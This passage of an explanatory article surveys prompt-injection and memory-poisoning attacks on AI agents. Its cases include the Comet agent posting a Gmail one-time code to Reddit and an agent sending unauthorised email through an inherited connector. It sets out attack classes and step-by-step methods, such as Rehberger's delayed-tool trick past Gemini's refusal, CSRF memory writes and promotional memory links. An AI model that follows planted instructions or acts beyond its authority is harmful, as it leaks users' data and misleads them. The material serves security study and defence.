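3. It opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could read the email address and one-time code in the reply and use them to take over the user's Perplexity account. A one-time code is supposed to prove that the person logging in can open the mailbox, but the agent could open it too.

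Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit each received requests from the user's own browser. The same-origin policy stops a script on Reddit from reading Gmail, but it didn't apply to the agent, which could move between the sites as the user could. The data also left through a site the user had chosen to visit, which a list of approved sites would probably have included.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Chaikin and Sahib then found in further testing that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. They reported it again but don't record a complete fix.

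### A Gmail connector that reached another application

The users in these attacks knew that the assistant could reach their accounts. In April 2026, a user discovered such access only after an agent sent an email, with no attacker involved. GitLab's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes the incident, which involved Paperclip, a program that can run OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The user had connected Gmail in ChatGPT's settings, but had not explicitly connected it in Paperclip or separately in Codex. An agent running under Paperclip could still use the connector, and it sent a real email from the user's account. After the user stepped in to stop the work, follow-up messages went out to retract the first.

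The user says this happened because the agent inherited connectors from OpenAI's apps, and that dangerous default settings made it worse. Someone who checked only Paperclip's settings could easily conclude that its agents had no access to mail. An instruction hidden in a code repository might then reach the mailbox of a person who thinks the agent can only work on code. The advisory doesn't describe such an attack.

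GitLab lists the flaw as high severity (8.7 out of 10) and all versions of Paperclip up to 2026.403.0 as affected. In mid-May 2026 it still listed no solution. The description of the flaw is based on one user's experience with one installation, and does not make clear how much of the problem lay in Paperclip and how much in the way OpenAI shares connectors between its products.

### How OpenAI trained Atlas against an automated attacker

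A vendor can block a route for sending out data after someone reports it, but it can also train the model to ignore hostile text. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it trained the model in Atlas to do this.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model that planted the resignation email. In this method, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attacking model proposed an injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran Atlas's agent against the injection and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model used this record to revise the injection, and could repeat the process several times before producing a final version.

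OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so it expected its own attacker to have an advantage over real ones. That advantage isn't absolute, because Radware had refined ShadowLeak partly by studying reasoning steps that Deep Research exposed.

OpenAI says the attacking model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent on the attacks that worked and used the attack records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. The post shows that the method finds attacks, but it gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it is unclear how much safer Atlas became.

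Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported doubts among outside experts. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which requires clearer limits on what the systems may do and whose instructions they follow. The Comet attack supports his point. Better training might have made the agent ignore the Reddit comment, but summarizing a Reddit page didn't require access to Gmail. OpenAI partly addressed this by advising Atlas users to stay logged out when a task didn't need a login, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to take whatever action an inbox requires.

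### How often injections succeed in late 2026

Models have become much more resistant to injected instructions since 2025, but how often attacks succeed still depends heavily on what the model is doing and how the testers made the attacks. Anthropic published detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, but it announced newer models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

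The tests used two kinds of safeguard. Prompt-injection probes check the results of tool calls for text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier, a program that can block a dangerous action before it happens. The browser test in the table used auto mode, and the others used only the probes.

| Fable 5.1's task | Scenarios | Attempts in each | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
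|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |
| Operating a desktop by sight and clicks | 14 | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |

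The browser result, zero successes in 110 scenarios, is very good and is the most relevant to attacks like the one on Comet. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, so the zero isn't due to injections the model never read. However, the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

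The coding tests are closer to a worst case. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk being caught each time they try.

Much of the coding result is also a side effect of another safeguard. Fable 5.1 has a filter that detects hacking-related requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test without injection safeguards, 21 of the 29 successes came after the session switched to an older model. A filter meant to stop users from misusing the model can therefore make the product easier for outsiders to hijack.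 Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

A separate Gray Swan benchmark compares models from different companies using 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a desktop. Without safeguards specific to injection, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 0.0% in tool use, the setting closest to a mail connector, and 4.1% on the desktop. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after fifteen attempts, at 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, so they may have had additional safeguards. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

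More capable models aren't always more resistant to injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, yet attacks on it succeeded in only 0.28% of browser attempts without safeguards. The same model can also score worse on a later version of a benchmark. In July 2026, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the model's rate was 4.8%. In the later test, filters could also redirect some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this didn't reduce resistance on the benchmark.

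### What a low rate means over many attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. Anthropic has called a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

Measured results grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The next table compares the two. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic.

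| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a desktop, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes, earlier attacker | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |

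The prediction is too high because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Some scenarios resist every attack, while others fail quickly. An average risk of 2% may therefore reflect a few tasks that are very easy to attack and many that are nearly safe, and the user generally doesn't know which are which.

An attacker can also send one email to many people instead of many emails to one person. The expected number of successes is then the number of assistants that read the email multiplied by the probability that an assistant follows the injected instruction, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 100,000 assistants read the email and 0.1% follow the instruction, about 100 users are affected. The email would have to reach more than 100,000 people, because many recipients won't have a connected assistant or won't ask it for anything that brings up the message.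 The attacker also needs a working way to get the data out.

The vendor gains some advantages over time. A large campaign is easier to notice than a single email, and once the vendor recognises an attack, it can block it for all users at once. The attacker may also learn little from failures, whereas Gray Swan's automated attacker could learn from every attempt during training. But if an injected instruction gets into the assistant's memory, the attacker may not need to send anything again, because every later session that retrieves the instruction is another attempt.

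## How hostile text is written into memory

An injected instruction outlasts its session only if it enters the memory that later sessions use. Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour.

Dash and colleagues model memory as a store, a write function and a retrieval function. They count a write as successful when the store then contains the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it. They assume a fairly weak attacker, who can only plant text in web pages, emails, documents and tool results that the agent will read. The attacker can't read or edit the store, change the agent's standing instructions, pose as the user or watch the model's reasoning.

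Some attackers can query the agent directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MINJA, an attack that puts hostile records into an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone. The attack matters most when several people share one memory, a case that Dash and colleagues leave out.

### Four write channels

A write channel is a route by which content becomes a stored memory. Dash and colleagues identify four and define each by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

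The simplest way to write to an assistant's memory is an explicit instruction. If a user tells the assistant to remember that a supplier has a new contact person, the assistant saves that. The instruction triggers the write and sets its content, so the model doesn't consider whether the information is worth saving. A similar sentence in the supplier's email can have the same effect, because the model can't reliably separate instructions from data.

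An agent's system prompt, the instructions that the application puts at the start of the context, may also include a standing policy to save relevant or important information. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has used wording of this kind. Anything the agent reads can then trigger a write if the model judges that it meets the policy, so the attacker doesn't have to issue a command. A false statement about how a supplier takes payment looks relevant, and such a vague policy gives the model little reason to leave it out. The model may also fail to distinguish whether the statement came from the user or from a stranger.

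Compaction is the third channel. When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, the agent summarises the history and stores the result. Some agents also do this when a session ends. What gets stored depends on the summarising prompt and the summary the model writes. These prompts usually contain no instruction to treat a web page differently from the user's words. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens, because a long enough document can fill the context while the hostile text is still in it.

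The last channel turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. Something in the task, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a successful finish, triggers the model to decide whether the steps are worth keeping. If the user asks the agent to save the task as a skill, that counts as an explicit instruction instead. If hostile text added a step to the task, the skill may include that step, and nothing inspects the skill before the agent saves it. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, also revises its skills as it uses them. It treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so later versions can build on the attacker's step.

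ChatGPT and Claude appear to use similar channels. Claude's unprompted saving resembles a standing policy, and ChatGPT's background process is closer to compaction.

### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack on these channels:

| Attack class | Write channel | What the attacker plants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Explicit instruction | A command to remember something, or a claim about what the user prefers |
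| Conditional command insertion | Explicit instruction | A command to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to an offer |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Compaction | One claim repeated several times, often in different words, so that the summary treats it as important |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | Standing policy | A false fact that reads like ordinary background information |
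| False precedent insertion | Standing policy | An invented record of a successful past task, with a hostile step in it |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Task to procedure | A task with a hostile step that the agent then saves as part of a skill |

The first three are "strong-signal" attacks, because the text contains commands, conditions or repetition that a filter could look for. The other three are "weak-signal" attacks. In one example, a network guide states that staff normally re-enter their password at a certain help-desk address. The sentence contains no command, and a filter can't determine from its wording whether the address belongs to the company or to an attacker.

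### What MPBench measured

To measure how often these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases. It has 600 cases for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. A language model wrote the cases from templates. The tasks cover seven areas, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. The attackers' goals include stealing passwords and bypassing identity checks.

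The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES with their default memory settings. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Each case has two parts:

1. The agent does a task that brings the hostile text into its context. Afterwards, a second model compares the agent's memory with the attacker's target instruction.
2. In a new session, the user asks about a related subject. The test then checks whether the agent's response reflects the stored instruction.

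The second measure, "retrieval success rate", tracks activation, in which the assistant retrieves a poisoned memory and behaves differently because of it. The rate covers only cases in which the write succeeded, so multiplying it by the write rate gives the share of all attacks that worked from start to finish. The table also lists that product for each class.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Took effect once stored | Start to finish | HERMES: stored | Took effect once stored | Start to finish |
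|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
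| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

HERMES stored the attacker's conditional commands in 76.00% of cases, and 92.76% of the stored commands affected the later session, which gives an overall rate of about 70.5%. OpenClaw stored them almost as often, in 67.89% of cases, but only 13.79% of those took effect, for an overall rate of about 9.4%. Most of the difference between the agents therefore arose after the commands were stored. Both overall rates assume that the user gives the reply the attacker is waiting for.

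Both agents stored conditional commands much more often than explicit ones. Dash and colleagues don't explain why, but the user's "yes" may make the write look like something the user asked for.

Averaged over the five classes that apply to both agents, about 5% of attacks worked from start to finish on OpenClaw and 44% on HERMES.

### Why HERMES did worse

HERMES stored 64.50% of the false facts, while OpenClaw stored 8.33%. Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues point out that HERMES's standing policy saves information more freely, which helps explain the gap. They also note that HERMES compacts memory at 2,200 characters, roughly the length of a one-page letter, so an attacker can easily supply enough text to reach the limit.

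The third feature is how the system retrieves memory. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is in the context whatever the user asks. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so a poisoned entry can affect the answer only if a search returns it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, previously used a similar design. Cisco showed that when its memory was poisoned, it recommended storing a secret key directly in a shared source file without a security warning. After Cisco reported its findings, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

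MPBench tested only two agents, which differ in several ways at once, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In each run they added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in later sessions.

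| Memory system | Runs in which it stored some of the hostile text | Later tasks in which it retrieved that text | Runs in which the agent later acted on it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 45.70% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 24.73% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 14.52% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 38.71% |

These storage rates are higher than MPBench's partly because Yang and colleagues also count fragments of the hostile text. The systems also process a record of every session, so nearly everything the agent reads can reach memory. Mem0 may have stored less because it uses a model to extract facts from the record, and this step can drop the hostile instruction.

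Retrieval made a large difference here too. Graphiti stored the hostile text about as often as A-MEM but retrieved it much less often. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which didn't include the instruction.

Memory was empty at the start of these runs. In longer runs with more varied tasks, Yang and colleagues also tested memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations. The systems stored the hostile text about as often as they did without those conversations, but it competed with other entries for retrieval and affected fewer later tasks, including none with Letta.

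### Limits of the study and results on newer models

For email, Slack and web browsing, MPBench placed hostile text beside the user's request, with a label marking it as outside data and a warning not to trust it. Real agents fetch such text through tools, often without a warning, so the write rates could be too low. The activation rates could be too high, because the second session was always about a related subject, and a real user may not return to the subject for months.

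Dash and colleagues also list testing only one model as a limitation. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) provide a check on this in *Hidden in Memory*, which tests six newer models. They combined documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories an attacker might want to plant. In 500 cases, the false memories were meant to change the assistant's beliefs, preferences or manner, and in another 200 they were meant to change what it does with tools.

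To find wording that worked across many documents, the researchers had one model propose attacks and another explain why they failed. They then tested the resulting template in two kinds of memory system. In one, the assistant's model saves memories with a tool. In the other, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save.

| Model | Own tool, beliefs and manner | Own tool, actions | Separate program, beliefs and manner | Separate program, actions |
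|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

When the models controlled their own memory, five of the six saved most of the false memories. These results aren't directly comparable with MPBench's, because Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack by trial and error. The refinement made a large difference. An older attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded against GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of the first group of cases.

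The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Even in more permissive setups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most attacks aimed at its actions, which suggests that its training partly explains its resistance.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public websites. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because they picked attacks that had already worked in their experiments, these figures show that successful attacks carry over to real products, but not how often attacks succeed in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

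### How well injection detectors catch poisoning

Memory poisoning and injected instructions arrive in the same emails and web pages, so a detector that recognises injected instructions might also catch memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on their attacks and on harmless text. One detector, PromptArmor, is a research method that shares its name with the security company.

| Detector, without retraining | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
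|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Its false alarm rate was low, but if one document in a thousand were hostile, it would still raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

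Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard caught more weak-signal attacks (46.66%) but slightly fewer strong-signal ones, and it flagged 5.33% of harmless text. CommandSans caught 61.00% of attacks, and its false alarm rate fell to 8.67%. PromptArmor got slightly worse.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural, because a weak-signal attack looks like legitimate content. They favour checking, when a memory is written, whether the agent should store that kind of information at all. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a scanner that searches documents for hostile passages and removes them. The best version scored above 0.96 at locating them. But their attacks contain an instruction to save a memory, which gives a scanner something to look for that a plausible false fact doesn't.

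### Johann Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

Soon after OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that it could be poisoned. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes attacks through a Google Doc from a connected account, an uploaded image and a web page. All three used the explicit-instruction channel. When the Google Doc contained a list of false statements, ChatGPT saved each one as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. Hostile text could also make ChatGPT delete all its memories.

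Planting a memory through a web page was harder because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything while browsing. Rehberger got past this a few times with a page containing a request for an image, followed by a request to save a memory. Delaying the write until a later message from the user also worked, though unreliably. Rehberger concluded that the protection probably came from the model's behaviour, since a fixed rule against saving memories after browsing would have stopped both methods.

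Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious version, which Rehberger sent to OpenAI in June. The planted memory made ChatGPT leak the user's messages in every new conversation. The attack sent the data out in an image's address, as Zenity's later attack on Google Drive did. It worked in the macOS app, which lacked an effective version of the address check that OpenAI had added to the website.

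OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. The fix closed the image route, but according to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still plant memories. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, but 2026 tests by Pulipaka and colleagues show that outside documents could still plant memories in ChatGPT.

Rehberger's attack on Gemini, published in February 2025, closely matches conditional command insertion. Gemini generally avoided calling sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it was processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how to get around that:

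1. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary.
2. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain false facts if the user gives a particular reply, such as "yes" or "no".
3. Gemini then asks whether the user would like to learn more.
4. The user answers, and Gemini saves the false facts as though the user had asked for that.

The protection applied while Gemini was reading the document, but Gemini wrote to memory one message later, in response to the user's own words. The attack left some traces, since the instruction was visible in the summary and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory.

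Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact but did not rule out a fix. Rehberger promised to update his post if Google released a fix, and the post contains no such update. Techzine reported that Google had earlier blocked one way of using the same delaying technique to send out data but took no further steps against the technique itself.

### A forged request to ChatGPT's memory

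In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX reported that attackers could use cross-site request forgery (CSRF) to write to ChatGPT's memory without relying on the model to follow hostile text. When a logged-in user clicked a link to a hostile page, a forged request added the attacker's instructions to memory.

This path falls outside the four channels because the write doesn't come from text that the model reads, so a better-trained model would not prevent it. The memory is also tied to the account, so one click on a home computer could affect the same person's conversations at work.

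In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to write a program, and the poisoned memory made ChatGPT include a command to fetch code from the attacker's server. LayerX describes the result as remote code execution, but the attack was less direct than that term suggests because the user still had to run the program. A news report copied in the AI Incident Database quotes a claim that such attacks didn't trigger "meaningful safeguards". LayerX itself is more cautious, saying that ChatGPT might block an attempt or show a mild warning that is easy to miss.

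The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas kept them logged in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few hostile pages. In LayerX's test of 103 real web attacks, Atlas let 97 through, while Chrome and Edge each stopped about half.

LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't easily check it. LayerX's account includes no reply from OpenAI and no date for a fix. OpenAI had made a general statement about the risks of Atlas a few days earlier, but not in response to this flaw. According to Fortune (2025), the statement mentioned systems for detecting attack campaigns and a mode that keeps the agent logged out of accounts.

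### Links that fill in the user's message

Many assistants accept links that open a new chat with a message already in the box. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how ChatGPT also submitted the message as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could write a link containing an instruction to save a memory, and a user who clicked the link would send that instruction to ChatGPT.

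The assistant receives the hostile text in such a link as the user's own message. Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker can't send messages as the user, and a defence that trusts the user's messages more than web pages would trust the hostile text as well.

Tenable reported the problem in April 2025, and OpenAI announced a fix for all users by the end of that month. A week later, Tenable found the problem remained. In July, OpenAI said it had added protection against automatic submission, which uses information from the browser about which site a request comes from. This is a standard defence against CSRF.

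The attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini described above were all researchers' demonstrations, but Microsoft (2026) found companies using prefilled links on the public. Over 60 days, its security team examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

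The companies typically put the link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The message requested a summary but also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Some links inserted entire passages of advertising copy. All the companies were real businesses, and they didn't need technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers promote as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, including a ready-made software package called CiteMET.

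Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many later recommendations changed. It counted only links in the email traffic it reviewed, so it would have missed website buttons whose links nobody had emailed. The search queries it published for other security teams match words such as "remember" and "trusted", and would miss prompts without those words.

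A biased recommendation can be harder to notice than a stolen password. If an assistant recommends one accounting program over another, the user has no obvious reason to suspect a button they clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft also warns that when an assistant remembers a site as authoritative, that trust may extend to any comment section on the site, where anyone can post.

Microsoft lists link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. For its own Copilot, it reports several protections, including filters for known injection patterns and separate handling of outside content, and says it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. It doesn't give the status of the other assistants.

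## How a poisoned memory acts later and what connectors add

A poisoned memory does nothing until a user's request triggers it in a later session. The attacker can't see that request, so the attack's success depends on how well the stored text fits it.

### How a stored entry comes back

Many memory systems search by meaning. An embedding model converts each stored entry into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system also converts the user's request into a vector, then scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. It adds the *k* highest-scoring entries to the context. In the five systems Yang and colleagues compared, *k* was 5, 10 or 20.

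Pulipaka and colleagues describe two other designs. In one, which they compare to Claude's conversation summaries, a separate model selects the relevant entries. In the other, which they use to represent ChatGPT, every entry goes into the context, as in HERMES.

They tested six models with the separate selecting model. Half of the later requests were about the same subject as the false memory.

| Type of false memory | Later request | Memory retrieved | Behaviour affected once retrieved |
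|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and manner | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Beliefs and manner | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Pulipaka and colleagues also combined these rates with the chance of planting the memory. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of cases aimed at beliefs and manner and 3.0–66.0% of those aimed at actions, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

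An attacker therefore does best with a memory that resembles something people ask for all the time. A planted entry about sending email gets a chance every day, while one about renewing a passport may wait for years. The attacker can also improve the match without seeing the user's memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, score a hostile text *p* against typical requests *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, using an embedding model *E*:

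Score(*p*) = (1/*n*) × [cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*₁)) + … + cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*ₙ))]

The attacker rewords the text until the average similarity passes a chosen threshold. Pulipaka and colleagues use almost the same method and check that the new wording keeps the original meaning.

An assistant can also retrieve a poisoned entry that doesn't match the request. Memora, one of the systems Yang and colleagues tested, stores short facts with links to records of the sessions they came from. In one run, the search returned a harmless fact, and its link brought in the record with the hostile text.

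Even then, the model may not act on what it retrieves. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, the agent acted on the hostile text in roughly a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved it, and in only 14% with Mem0. They then had a second model revise the text, using a description of each memory system and feedback from trial runs. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the share of those retrievals that changed the agent's behaviour rose from 24% to 64%. Getting the text retrieved and getting the model to act on it are separate problems for an attacker, and here most of the gain came from the second.

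### A false fact needs no command

Suppose a stranger emails the user to say that Dana, the supplier's contact person, has a new email address. The assistant saves the address. A week later the user asks it to send Dana the revised contract, and the assistant looks up the saved address and sends the contract to the stranger.

The stored text contains only a value that the assistant needs to carry out the user's command. Gmail receives a normal request to send a normal message. As with MPBench's weak-signal attacks, the memory contains no instruction for a filter to find or for the model to refuse.

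Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compared false facts with other kinds of planted content. They ran 486 cases with five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance tasks. After the hostile text had a chance to enter the agent's stored data, they ended the session, deleted the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary request in a new one. On average:

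- The agent stored the hostile content in 77.4% of cases.
- When it had stored the content, the content entered the later context 86.3% of the time.
- Once there, it changed the result 64.6% of the time.

Attacks succeeded from start to finish in 41.9% of cases. The rate was 73.6% for false facts, 35.5% for attempts to change what the agent did, and only 6.8% for planted preferences. These rates cover files and application data as well as memory. The rate for preferences seems low given that Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories about preferences and beliefs often worked. However, they had refined their attack by trial and error and reported preferences together with beliefs and manner, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

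A wrong value in memory can also leave the rest of the task intact. In an example from *MemHarmBench*, an agent remembers a note that names the wrong company as the recipient of reimbursements. After the researchers remove the note and start a new session, the agent writes a complete and orderly expense summary with the wrong recipient. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules planted through outside content redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In about 56% of cases, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the task and showed no sign of trouble, such as looping or contradicting itself. These rates cover only rules that the agent had already stored, and the first task had explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention, so they provide little evidence of how often a stranger could plant such a rule.

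### The GhostWriter attack

Torres and colleagues built GhostWriter, an attack on an office assistant that handles a user's email and calendar. When a message or invitation arrives, the assistant automatically processes it and writes something about it to memory. An attacker can therefore reach the memory by sending an email, and the user doesn't have to ask the assistant for anything until the attack takes effect.

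The attacker can't log in as the user, query the assistant, open the memory store, or influence the user's later requests or how the system searches. An outsider knows only what is public, such as names on a company website. An insider, such as a contractor, also knows about colleagues and current projects, and can write a more convincing message. To guess what the user might ask, the attacker sorts a public collection of Enron emails into topics and rewords the hostile message to match the right topic. In the tests, the attacker's embedding model differed from the one the assistants used, so the match didn't depend on knowing which model they used.

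The team adapted five existing memory agents (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to the same office tools. They ran each agent on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent first built a memory from 32 emails and calendar events covering a simulated working week. The researchers then tried 16 attack scenarios, usually five times each, and restored the clean memory before each scenario.

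| Stage | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stores the hostile content | About 98% | 100% for most agents; lower only for Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they save |
| Later request retrieves it | About 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek | 79–100% with those two models; as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama |
| Agent acts on it | About 60% | From 28% for ExpeL with Llama; ExpeL reached at most 63% with any model |

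ExpeL stores records of how earlier tasks went, and Torres and colleagues think it resisted the attacks better because it treats a memory as an example rather than a fact. MemoryOS with Llama also had a low rate, 42%, but that was because it often failed to carry out the user's request at all. The paper describes activation as measured after retrieval, so the share of all attacks that worked from start to finish may be somewhat below 60%.

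Each scenario had two versions. One gave the assistant orders, and the other stated false facts or made polite requests. The second version was much less successful at making the assistant exceed its authority, for example by sending mail without the review the user required, because the assistant tended to treat it as optional guidance. But GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for prompt injection, flagged only 6% of the second versions, compared with 85% of the orders. Another detector, DataFilter, flagged no examples of either version.

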